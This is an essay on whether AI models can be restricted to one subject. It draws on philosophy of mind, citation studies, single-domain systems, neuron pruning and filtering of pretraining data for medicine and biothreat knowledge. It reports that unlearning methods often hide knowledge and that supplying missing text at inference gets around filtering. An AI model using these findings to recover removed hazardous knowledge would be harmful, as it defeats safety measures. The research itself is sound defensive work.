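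In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that when people decide what to believe, the relevant evidence may come from anything else they know. In principle, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only someone could think of a way to connect them. He added that people judge a belief partly by how well it fits with all their others, for instance by whether it makes the whole set simpler, and they can't judge that by looking at one subject.

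In 2012 Fusa Miyake and her colleagues found a way to connect botany with astronomy. They reported that Japanese cedars had taken up an unusual amount of carbon-14 in AD 774 and 775. Most scientists now think the cause was an enormous eruption of particles from the Sun. Nobody drawing a boundary around solar astronomy in 1983 would have thought to include tree rings.

Fodor thought perception was an exception to this. He held that it works in modules, by which he meant mental systems with access to only a little of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Your knowledge of their length doesn't reach the system that produces the appearance. So even on Fodor's view, a system can do a difficult job with fixed, limited information, as long as the job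 isn't deciding what to believe in general.

The usual reply to Fodor is that a fact can be relevant without being relevant often. Astronomers learned about one extraordinary event from tree rings, but they had predicted eclipses for centuries without them. Quine himself later granted that a prediction usually involves only a modest cluster of statements, not the whole of science. An astronomy system without botany would occasionally miss something, as human astronomers do.

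This reply shows that a restricted system could be useful, but not that someone can list in advance what it needs. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), the philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes two ways in which a mental system can be limited. It may be permanently unable to use most of a person's knowledge, or it may use only a little on each occasion but be able to draw it from anywhere. Carruthers thinks the second kind of limit is enough to explain how people reason without considering everything they know. But only the first kind gives a developer a boundary. If a subject needs only a few outside facts at a time, but different ones each time, a developer who wants to allow all of them has to let in nearly everything.

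### What scientists cite

Citations give a rough idea of how often scientists draw on distant fields. In *The conservative turn in science*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 816 million citations among 56 million papers published since 1960 and classified into 252 subfields. They found at least one citation between the two subfields in 98.4% of possible pairs. In 1960, about half of the pairs that span two broad domains, such as the life sciences and the social sciences, had no link. Almost all of these cross-domain pairs are now linked, but the average strength of the links has barely changed.

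Both Fodor and his critics would predict something close to that, since almost any field can bear on almost any other, but most pairs seldom do. The 98.4% is probably a little too high, because software assigns the papers to subfields, and with this many citations even rare mistakes would link unrelated fields.

How much a field borrows is harder to say, because it depends on how finely one divides science. Larivière and Gingras, in *Measuring Interdisciplinarity*, give the example of a particle physics paper with 30 references, of which 12 are to particle physics, 8 to other parts of physics and 10 to other disciplines. A third of the references fall outside physics, but 60% fall outside particle physics.

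Larivière and Gingras divided science into 14 disciplines and 143 specialties, and classified about 470 million references from 1900 to 2010. Over that period, the share of references that stayed within the same specialty fell from 70% to 40% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 50% to about 35% in medicine. In the natural sciences, though, references to other disciplines became less common for some decades after 1945. In the social sciences, about half of all references went to other disciplines by 2010. A boundary that suited a specialty in 1950 would exclude much more of what its members read today than it did then.

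Fields differ greatly in how much knowledge they need from other fields. *Analyzing the inter-domain vs intra-domain knowledge flows* (Abramo and D'Angelo, 2024) sorted about two million papers from 2015 into 254 categories and counted how many of their citations up to 2022 came from the same category.

| Category | Average share of citations from the same category |
|---|---|
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 82.0% |
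| Mathematics | 75.7% |
| Particle physics | 66.0% |
| Law | 65.7% |
| All papers | 38.3% |
| General psychology | 13.5% |
| General biology | 11.7% |
| Biophysics | 9.9% |

Only 31 of the 254 categories received more than half of their citations from within the same category. None of the eight chemistry categories did, but most of their citations may still have come from within chemistry. When an organic chemist cites a paper in inorganic chemistry, it counts as a citation from another category.

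Abramo and D'Angelo counted the citations a field receives, which show who uses its results, but a restricted system needs the results that the field itself uses. Larivière and Gingras found almost identical trends in citations received and references made for broad groups of disciplines, but the two can differ for a single field. For example, mathematicians could in principle read only mathematics and still get most of their citations from engineers. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) measured psychology's outgoing references and found that psychologists cite medicine over 16 percentage points more than the average field does.

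Most of the borrowing that does happen is between closely related fields. Zhang and colleagues allowed each paper up to three subfields and counted a citation once for every pairing of the citing and cited papers' subfields. In 18.9% of these counts, the two papers had no subfield in common, though this isn't a simple share of citations because one citation can be counted several times. Averaged over subfields, the figure fell from between 50 and 60% in 1960 to between 20 and 30% now, as papers increasingly drew on work that overlapped with their own.

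Even a perfect citation count would miss most of what Lenat wanted to record. Astronomers use calculus and optics but rarely cite a source for either, and nobody cites one for the fact that water flows downhill. Scientists also cite work they didn't need. Astronomy's 82% means that current astronomy research mainly interests other astronomers, but a system might still need more than astronomy papers to learn the subject.

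### Does the list stop growing?

These measures give very different results for medicine. An average concept in SNOMED CT depends on 0.05% of the vocabulary, while clinical papers get 62% of their citations from outside their own specialty. MYCIN failed because it lacked knowledge that any nurse has. These results are compatible because defining a disease, researching it and treating someone who has it are different tasks. Defining a disease requires the least knowledge from outside medicine and treating it probably requires the most, so a developer has to know a system's task as well as its subject.

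A developer could collect real questions in a subject, write down every outside fact needed to answer each one, and see whether later questions keep adding to the list. Whether the list stops growing is a better guide than any single percentage. Lenat and Feigenbaum's experience suggests that it sometimes does. They thought that between 50 and 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many practical tasks, and that about as many again would cover most of the rare cases. This was true of identifying molecules, but not of understanding newspaper stories, where every new page required more knowledge.

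The amount of outside knowledge that pure mathematics needs should level off quickly, because a proof can use only the axioms and what follows from them. Most other subjects include some tasks whose needs level off and others whose needs keep growing. If a drug-chemistry assistant only has to explain how existing drugs act on their receptors, it needs a good deal of physiology, but the number of receptors is limited and most of the physiology will be the same next year. If people can also ask it whether they should take a drug, it may need to know that grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin in the blood, that some patients drive lorries at night, and that others are fasting for Ramadan.

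## Can a capable system be trained on one subject alone?

Developers have already trained capable systems on one subject alone, for some subjects. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and no other chess knowledge, not even records of human games. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and in less than a day it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. DeepMind used the same method to train separate programs for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

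Chess was always going to be the easiest case, but single-subject systems also do very well with proteins and the weather, which nobody invented.

### Chess, proteins and the weather

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters from a 20-letter alphabet, one for each kind of amino acid in the chain. AlphaFold 2 uses that string, along with similar strings from other organisms, to predict the position of each atom in the folded chain. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished shapes, its typical error was less than the width of an atom.

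GraphCast, a weather program that DeepMind described in 2023, takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one. Each snapshot gives temperature, wind and other quantities at about a million points around the globe. GraphCast learned from 39 years of these records. It can make a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

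In all three cases, the format of the input and output sets the domain boundary. AlphaZero's input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids showing where the pieces stand, and its output is a move. Nobody has to decide whether a question about medicine belongs to chess, because the program cannot take such a question as input.

The format keeps these programs within their subjects, but it doesn't explain why they are so good at them. To become that good, they also needed a great deal of data and a target that a computer can score, such as a won game, a measured shape or the next day's weather. AlphaZero could generate its own data by playing as many games as it needed.

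The programs for proteins and weather still depend on outside knowledge, but people applied it before training. Meteorologists produced GraphCast's records by using a physical model of the atmosphere to fill the gaps between observations, so the records reflect decades of physics. Laboratories spent years measuring the protein shapes used to train AlphaFold. In both cases, only the results of this outside work had to be in the training data. This approach is good where it works, but someone has to know in advance which results the system will need.

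A format also can't exclude anything written in the same symbols. AlphaFold's format completely excludes politics, but it allows toxins because the same twenty letters for amino acids can represent both insulin and the proteins in snake venom.

### Where a self-driving car may drive

Engineers list the conditions in which a self-driving car may drive, because they can't list everything it might have to handle on the road. J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, calls this list the operational design domain. It can cover the type of road, the place, the time of day, the weather and the traffic. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, groups the conditions under scenery, the environment and moving things such as other vehicles. Engineers can then replace a word like "rain" with a limit in millimetres per hour.

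The first version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in 2021, worked only on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic and at up to 60 km/h. When the car was about to leave those conditions, it signalled the driver to take over. If the driver didn't respond within about ten seconds, it braked to a stop with its hazard lights on. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so J3016 requires it to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over.

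An operational design domain can have a very clear boundary because sensors can measure speed, rain and position. But it isn't closed, because these conditions don't determine what will happen within it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi was on a San Francisco street where it had permission to drive when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into its path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, as its fallback required, and dragged her about 20 feet.

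The developers of a language model could copy some of this by specifying who may use the model and for what kind of document, and by having it hand over to a person when those conditions fail. The measurements would be harder to copy, because no sensor detects whether a question is about chemistry.

### Learning the hard task without the easy ones

A narrow format and plenty of data may not be enough if a subject's hardest skills are built from simpler ones. To study this, Michaud and colleagues designed an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity, which only involves counting ones.

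Each example is a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits are switches, and each switch selects certain positions in the rest of the string. With two switches, for example, the first might select positions 1 and 3, and the second positions 2 and 4. The answer is 1 if the selected positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

| Switches | Rest of the string | Digits selected | Answer |
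|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 | All four, with three ones | 1 |

The first two rows are simple tasks and the third is a composite task. The network receives only strings and answers, so it has to learn which positions matter.

The real experiment had four switches and 64 other digits. Each simple task used four digits, so the composite task used 16. When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 networks learned it.

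The composite task is hard to learn directly because partial knowledge doesn't help. Even a network that has found 15 of the 16 digits can't do better than chance, since the last digit can flip the answer. Once a network has learned the simple tasks, it only has to combine four results. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of the network works out the simple answers and the second combines them. Networks with only one such layer did learn more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

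In most real subjects, partial knowledge helps more than it does in this contrived task. A chess beginner who knows only that a queen is worth more than a pawn will win some games. Michaud and colleagues aren't sure that real tasks show as strong an effect.

The simple tasks also aren't really a different subject. A developer who trained a model only on chemistry research papers might run into this problem, but could fix it by adding school chemistry. The experiment would be evidence against single-subject training only where the simpler skills belong to other subjects, as arithmetic does for chemistry. This worry differs from the breadth hypothesis, which was that a system needs distant knowledge to cope with surprises.

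### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If training a narrow model from scratch is too slow, developers can train a general one and delete what they don't want. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two separate families of the counting tasks. They deleted neurons, the units that make up a network, starting with those that mattered least to the first family. They hoped to keep the first family's composite task and lose the second's.

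Researchers who tried to remove one task from a network by deleting neurons, while keeping another task, often couldn't remove it permanently. After they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the task they wanted to keep, a little further training often brought back some of the other. The two tasks shared neurons, though how many depended heavily on the random numbers each network started from, and in some networks the unwanted task disappeared permanently.

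They got better results by adding a penalty before deleting anything. They trained the network further on the first composite task, minimising

*L* + λ(‖θ₁‖ + ‖θ₂‖ + … + ‖θₙ‖)

where *L* is the error on that task, θⱼ is the list of weights attached to neuron *j*, ‖θⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty tends to push all of a neuron's weights to zero together, so neurons that don't help with the task fade away. In the network they describe in detail, they could then delete many more neurons, and the second task didn't come back at any stage.

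This worked less well in their attempt to narrow a language model to Python. The penalty made its predictions slightly worse, and deleting neurons first and retraining afterwards was more efficient. They didn't test the narrowed models outside Python, so it is unknown how much the models retained about other subjects, such as Roman history.

Making a Python model by deleting parts of a general model took less data than training one of the same size from scratch. The same was true for a much simpler task, recognising handwritten even digits. This is awkward for anyone who wants a narrow system for safety, because the method that needs less data starts with a model that already contains the knowledge they want to exclude.

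### Does each neuron have one job?

Deleting a subject would be easier if each neuron did one identifiable thing. Researchers used to doubt this, partly because of a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that such cases came mostly from fixable faults in early networks and from weak tools. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides seem to have one main job, and another 7% seem to have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and "do it yourself".

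*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), based on work done at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in the paper adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel.

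That neuron arguably has one function, supplying the name John. But both cybersecurity and biblical studies use it, so a developer who deleted it to remove cybersecurity would also damage biblical studies. Most functions are much narrower than a subject, and many subjects use them. A Python program, for example, contains brackets and numbers, as a tax form does, and its comments are in English. So Cammarata can be right about neurons, and Michaud and colleagues can also be right that no separate set of neurons handles Python.

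Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons were related to it. Larger models also seem to use more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

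Michaud and colleagues chose neurons with a simple score and admit that a cleverer method might do better. The new work gives developers better tools. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues can describe a neuron in a sentence and use the description to predict when it will fire. But developers who can tell what a neuron does can't necessarily remove a subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge seem to have hidden it instead.

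### Models trained on medicine, law and finance

A subject that people write about in ordinary language lacks the main advantage of chess. Its format is text, which can express anything.

Around 2020, researchers trained several models from scratch, each on one kind of professional writing. PubMedBERT learned from biomedical papers, and LEGAL-BERT from legislation, court cases and contracts. SciBERT learned from scientific papers, of which 82% were biomedical and 18% were in computer science, according to *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025). These small models label text, for instance by picking out drug names, but don't hold conversations.

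Researchers disagreed about whether to train a model on the subject from scratch or continue training a general model on it, as *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) recounts. PubMedBERT's developers argued for starting from scratch because a model with an everyday vocabulary has to break a word like "naloxone" into meaningless fragments. But a French team later got competitive results by continuing to train a general model, at a fraction of the cost.

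Larger single-subject models followed, and some did surprisingly well. BioMedLM, which Stanford researchers trained only on biomedical papers, correctly answered 57% of the four-option questions on a medical entrance exam. In 2022 Meta trained Galactica on a mostly scientific collection that included 48 million papers. Galactica beat two larger models trained on ordinary web text on a broad set of general tests. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because Galactica also wrote fluent nonsense. BloombergGPT, a financial model from 2023, was only partly specialized, since almost half of its training text was general.

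By 2026 nearly everyone was adapting general models. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models on medical cases, and the general models consistently beat the medical ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, while the medical model MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, about the same as Google's small general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. But these models differ in many ways besides subject. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found a similar pattern and warns that it doesn't show medical training is useless, since the general models were often newer and larger.

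Comparing each medical model with the general model it came from is fairer, and the results are mixed. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical training helped on most of its tests. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains of about 17% and 20% for two medical models, but Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the best average score. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tested how well models judge medical research articles, found a significant difference between only one medical model and its general counterpart. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Meta's Llama did worse than the original at understanding medical jargon.

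These medical models all started as general models, so the results show whether more medical training helps a model already trained on many other subjects, not whether a capable model can be trained on medicine alone.

He, Frei and Schmitt (2026), in *The Word and the Way*, tested the question more directly with small German models that label medical text. Training from scratch on medical text worked well for highly specialised hospital notes, while further training a general model suited more ordinary medical prose. This may be because hospital notes, with their abbreviations and missing verbs, are almost a separate language.

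The team's training text also shows how hard it is to find enough material on one subject. German privacy law makes most hospital notes unavailable, so about 40% of the words came from American hospital notes that the team translated by machine. Another 22% came from a publisher whose journals cover the history and teaching of the health professions, so even a model trained only on medicine learned some history and educational theory.

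In the best recent experiment on larger models, Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, 2026) used software to sort a large collection of web text into 16 groups by meaning, then trained one specialist model on each. Some specialists trained only on their own group from the start, while others began as copies of a model that had first trained on the whole collection. At 1.3 billion parameters per model, the specialists that shared about 40 billion tokens of general training did about as well as a model trained on everything throughout, and those that started from scratch did much worse.

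The training budget complicates this seemingly strong evidence that a specialist needs other subjects. Seto and colleagues fixed the total number of training tokens across all 16 specialists. With a total of 240 billion tokens and no shared training, each specialist saw 15 billion. When 40 billion of those tokens were shared, each saw 52.5 billion, because the shared tokens counted towards the total only once. The specialists trained from scratch may have done badly only because they saw less text. Much smaller models, with 125 million parameters, did better without shared training. They had enough text for their size and may not have had the capacity to learn other subjects.

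### Knowledge or practice?

A chemistry-only language model could fail because it lacks a fact from another subject, such as how the liver breaks down a drug. It could also fail because it has had too little practice in reading and reasoning, so that it loses track of a long argument or misses how "unless" changes the meaning of a sentence. Text on almost any subject could supply that practice.

The difference matters because a developer can supply a missing fact only by letting in some of the outside subject, but might be able to supply missing practice with text that carries no dangerous knowledge, or no knowledge at all.

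An open-book exam can help distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of practice. If a model succeeds once it is given the missing facts, it lacked knowledge, and if it still fails, it probably lacked practice. *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a similar test, though the study was designed to examine model size. Its model, with only 0.1 billion parameters, trained on 29.5 billion tokens of general text and then on medical text. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the model scored within 2.9 percentage points of a medical model 70 times its size. On a licensing exam that relied on memory, it did little better than guessing. So a small model can learn to read medical text without storing much medicine. Because this one trained on general text first, the results don't show whether it learned to read from that text or from the medical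 text.

Some of the practice can come from material with no subject. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers first trained models on strings produced by formal languages and simple algorithms, such as nested brackets, and then on ordinary text, computer code or mathematics. The strings made up only 0.1 to 0.3% of the data, but these models learned all three kinds of material better than models trained without the strings. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) cites a similar result, in which text from formal languages was more useful per token than English for training a billion-parameter model.

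This is the closest thing yet to Drexler's idea of a learner that has abilities but no facts, though it is still far from it. In these experiments, training on abstract strings gave models a head start on ordinary text but didn't replace it, so a model still needs English text to learn English. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers showed that very small models could write fluent English after training only on simple children's stories. Those stories need hardly any knowledge of science or politics, but they are full of children who want things, hide things and feel sad when they lose them, so they would be a poor choice for a developer trying to keep out human psychology.

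A capable system might be trained on mathematics alone, since people can write mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check. A developer who gives up on English may also be able to choose a better network design. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) tuned the designs of small models separately for seven collections of text. Every model improved, but the designs tuned for mathematics did badly on ordinary language.

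A fairer version of Apple's experiment would help for chemistry or medicine in English. Researchers could train three models on the same chemistry papers, then give the first more chemistry, the second abstract exercises and the third general text, with the same number of tokens for each. If the second did as well as the third on an open-book exam, the model would have needed only practice. If the third still did better on a closed-book exam, the developer could use the questions that made the difference to find out which other subjects chemistry needs.

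## Can a subject be filtered out of a model's training data?

A developer can also train a model on everything except one subject. This leaves plenty of text for the model to learn reading and reasoning from. But the developer first has to find the passages that cover the unwanted subject, and most subjects are scattered through text about other things.

Rathi and Radford's experiment with medicine is the most detailed test of whether a subject can be filtered out of training data. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, but even a fairly small model can learn some medicine. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which they wanted to keep. A developer trying to remove knowledge of biological weapons would likewise have to decide where to stop filtering.

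### What counts as medicine?

Their definition of medicine includes human physiology and neurology, symptoms and treatments, medical devices, medical genetics, and "virology, immunology, pathology, and disease". It excludes cosmetic surgery, health policy and "non-medical biochemistry or genetics", among other things. Calling some biochemistry "non-medical" assumes that someone can already tell what is medical.

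Virology counts as medicine in this experiment because the definition mostly follows the researchers' exam questions, and one set of these has a section on virology. The Gene Ontology excludes disease but covers the genes that microbes use to infect people. A page about how a flu virus gets into a cell could therefore be medicine in this experiment and ordinary biology in the Gene Ontology.

Defining the subject by exams makes sense in an experiment, because the researchers remove roughly what they will later measure. But a developer who wants to keep medicine out of a product has no exam that defines medicine.

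*Deep Ignorance* also borrowed its boundary for biological weapons. It used an existing multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, and about 24,000 papers collected for the same project as the test. The test's questions are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. The paper acknowledges that a real product needs a carefully defined boundary, that defining one usually leaves grey areas people can exploit, and that it didn't attempt to do so.

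In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled each article with the one topic that Wikipedia's own classification software scored highest. An article on penicillin could reasonably be classed as biology, medicine or chemistry, but it had to be given a single label.

### Whole documents or single words

The simplest method is to remove every document that a classifier considers medical. Rathi and Radford's document classifier picked out 18% of the collection, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering them out needlessly removed the non-medical half and left in any medical sentences in the other 82% of documents.

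Token filtering deals with both problems by working on single words and pieces of words. The model still trains on the document, but it isn't rewarded for predicting the medical tokens. There are two versions, masking and removal. Masking leaves those tokens visible as context, which keeps the sentences readable, though the model may learn something about medical words by using them to predict the words around them. Removal also hides the medical tokens from the model by replacing them with a placeholder.

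Billions of tokens are too many to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford started from a tool that breaks down the internal activity of Gemma 2, a Google model, into thousands of features with short descriptions, such as "references to health and medical information". They had another language model, Claude, sort the descriptions into medical and non-medical, and kept 600 medical features. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. The label could then spread to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

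Running this process on the whole collection would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate its labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each word, because a word like "virus" might belong to medicine or computer security.

In practice, language models that already had a good deal of medical knowledge drew most of the boundary. *Deep Ignorance* also used one, Llama 3.3, to choose its list of suspicious keywords. Filtering a subject out of a model's training data apparently requires another model that already has knowledge of that subject.

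### What the filtered models knew

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. To compare them, they measured each filtered model's loss on medical articles and estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. If the filtered model used an amount *C*<sub>f</sub> and the ordinary model would need only *C*<sub>b</sub>, then

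slowdown = *C*<sub>f</sub> / *C*<sub>b</sub>

For the largest models, document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. So the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Both methods were more effective in larger models.

The 7,000 is probably less certain than the 30, because it seems to rely on extending the curve below the smallest model trained. When developers increase a model's size and its training text together, computation grows roughly with the square of the size, so the smallest model still used about 1/900 as much computation as the largest.

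The exam results don't depend on that calculation. The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss on exams in the retained subjects, although they mention that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

The models' written answers show more clearly what they were missing. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly said contaminated food, while a model trained with masking said bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with document filtering linked botulism to food poisoning but named the wrong germs, which suggests that it had learned some medicine from documents the filter left in. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all the filtered models gave temperatures, and one described a cold as "a lack of heat". The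 filtered models could write fluently and use "cold" in its everyday sense, but they lacked the medical facts.

*Deep Ignorance* used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. The team flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 keywords. On a test mixture of scientific papers and web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were relevant, which isn't surprising given keywords as broad as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". The team tried removing every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training, and also tried removing only those their second classifier confirmed.

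| Filter used throughout training | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, each answer rated separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the biothreat questions. Filtering lowered the model's score to that level when it had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered model scored higher when it could compare the options, but that may reflect test-taking technique more than knowledge of biology. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, though some clues may remain in the other questions.

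Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. The models trained on data filtered by the second classifier scored about one point higher than the unfiltered model, but a difference that small between single training runs may not mean much.

The filtered models also did well on an open-book exam that gave them scientific abstracts containing the answers, so a user who can supply the missing text can get around the filter. Filtering does tend to make a model harder to retrain on the missing subject, though not impossible.

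### How much biology goes with the medicine

A classifier scores each token or document, and the developer sets the score above which text is removed. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. Stricter filters made the models worse at medicine, but also at everything else. For the same loss of ability in medicine, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

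*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used a similar set-up but measured the loss on the text of the correct answer instead of an exam score. Loss is a finer measure because it rises when the model becomes less confident in the correct answer, even if the model still picks it. The document filter ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of all tokens. The table shows how much the loss rose for the largest models, which have about a billion parameters, compared with a model trained on all the data.

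| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then erasure after training | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Document filtering with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

With either kind of filtering alone, the loss on biology rose by about a third as much as the loss on medicine, while the loss on other subjects barely changed. This fits the exam results, because a model can assign noticeably lower probability to biology text and still give mostly the same answers.

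DETER filters documents and also, at regular intervals during training, adjusts the model to predict the most medical of the removed documents *worse*. Compared with filtering alone, this added 2.82 to the medical loss and only 0.15 to the biology loss, so it seems possible to remove much more medicine without losing much more biology. The medical loss may overstate how much was removed, though, because a model can get a very high loss by giving medical words low probability while retaining some knowledge of them. Classifier mistakes also do more harm with this method. If the classifier wrongly marks a biology article as highly medical, the model is trained to predict that article worse instead of just not learning from it.

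Shilov and colleagues compared a weak filter with a strong one. The weak filter removed only the Wikipedia articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The strong filter also removed articles labelled as medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment.

The model trained with the strong filter learned less biology than the one trained with the weak filter, so the weak filter must have left some biology in articles about the other sciences. The strong filter also reduced knowledge of those sciences much more, as expected, since it removed them. Both filters slightly improved knowledge of culture, geography and history, because those subjects made up more of the training.

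Even the weak filter, which removed no articles labelled as chemistry or medicine, made the model worse at the neighbouring sciences than a model trained on everything. Some of the biology articles probably contained useful chemistry, and knowing some biology may also help a model to understand medicine. Better labels could keep that chemistry in the training data, but they couldn't prevent losses in medicine that come from not knowing biology. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from each cause.

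Shilov and colleagues also tried to rely less on labels. They reserved a small part of the network for biology and allowed text labelled as biology to change only that part. They trained on some of the other text with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest of the network would work without it. They trained the whole network as usual on most of the remaining text. After training, they set the weights in the reserved part to zero.

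They hoped that the network would learn to process biology in the reserved part, and that biology hidden in other articles would then end up there too. This partly worked. The resulting model had less knowledge of biology than the one trained with the strong filter, but it retained more of the neighbouring sciences, though not as much as the model trained with the weak filter. Its general knowledge roughly matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation.

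The researchers tested the same idea on children's stories in English and Spanish, where they knew the language of every text. They tried to remove Spanish while deliberately leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The resulting model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish text. With plain filtering, it would have learned from all of that text. Spanish is easier to separate than biology, though, because almost every word shows which language it belongs to, whereas biology shares most of its words with other subjects.

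### Can software tell the topics apart?

Researchers usually grade a classifier on two things. Precision is the share of the items it picks that belong to the topic, and recall is the share of the topic's items that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. On separating medicine from everything else, Rathi and Radford's classifiers scored 0.94 for documents and 0.89 for tokens.

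Dividing medicine into topics is harder. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, wanted to collect medical text, not remove it, and trained a classifier to sort French health pages into 15 topics. They tested it on 10,000 pages. These are eight of the results:

| Topic | Pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health and policy | 2,036 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
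| Advice for patients | 1,984 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Biomedical science | 296 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Drugs, trials and regulation | 298 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Cases of single patients | 234 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Clinical guidelines | 379 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Not clearly about health, or too short to tell | 404 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Other health | 22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A larger language model supplied the "correct" labels, so these scores measure how closely the classifier agrees with that model. The classifier also had more examples of the common topics to learn from, which probably explains part of why it scored higher on them. It found only 54% of the clinical guidelines, so a developer who used it to remove only guidelines would miss nearly half of them.

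The classifier didn't correctly label any of the pages in "Other health", a category for health pages that fit nowhere else and otherwise have little in common.

The classifier did poorly on the pages that weren't clearly about health, which are more relevant to the outer boundary of medicine. An earlier filter had removed most pages on other subjects, so the ones that remained were mostly hard cases. The Swedish coders had the same trouble with doctor visits for reasons other than illness. Software can sort most text into medical and non-medical quite well, but its mistakes are concentrated near the boundary, where a developer who wants to keep biology needs it to be accurate.

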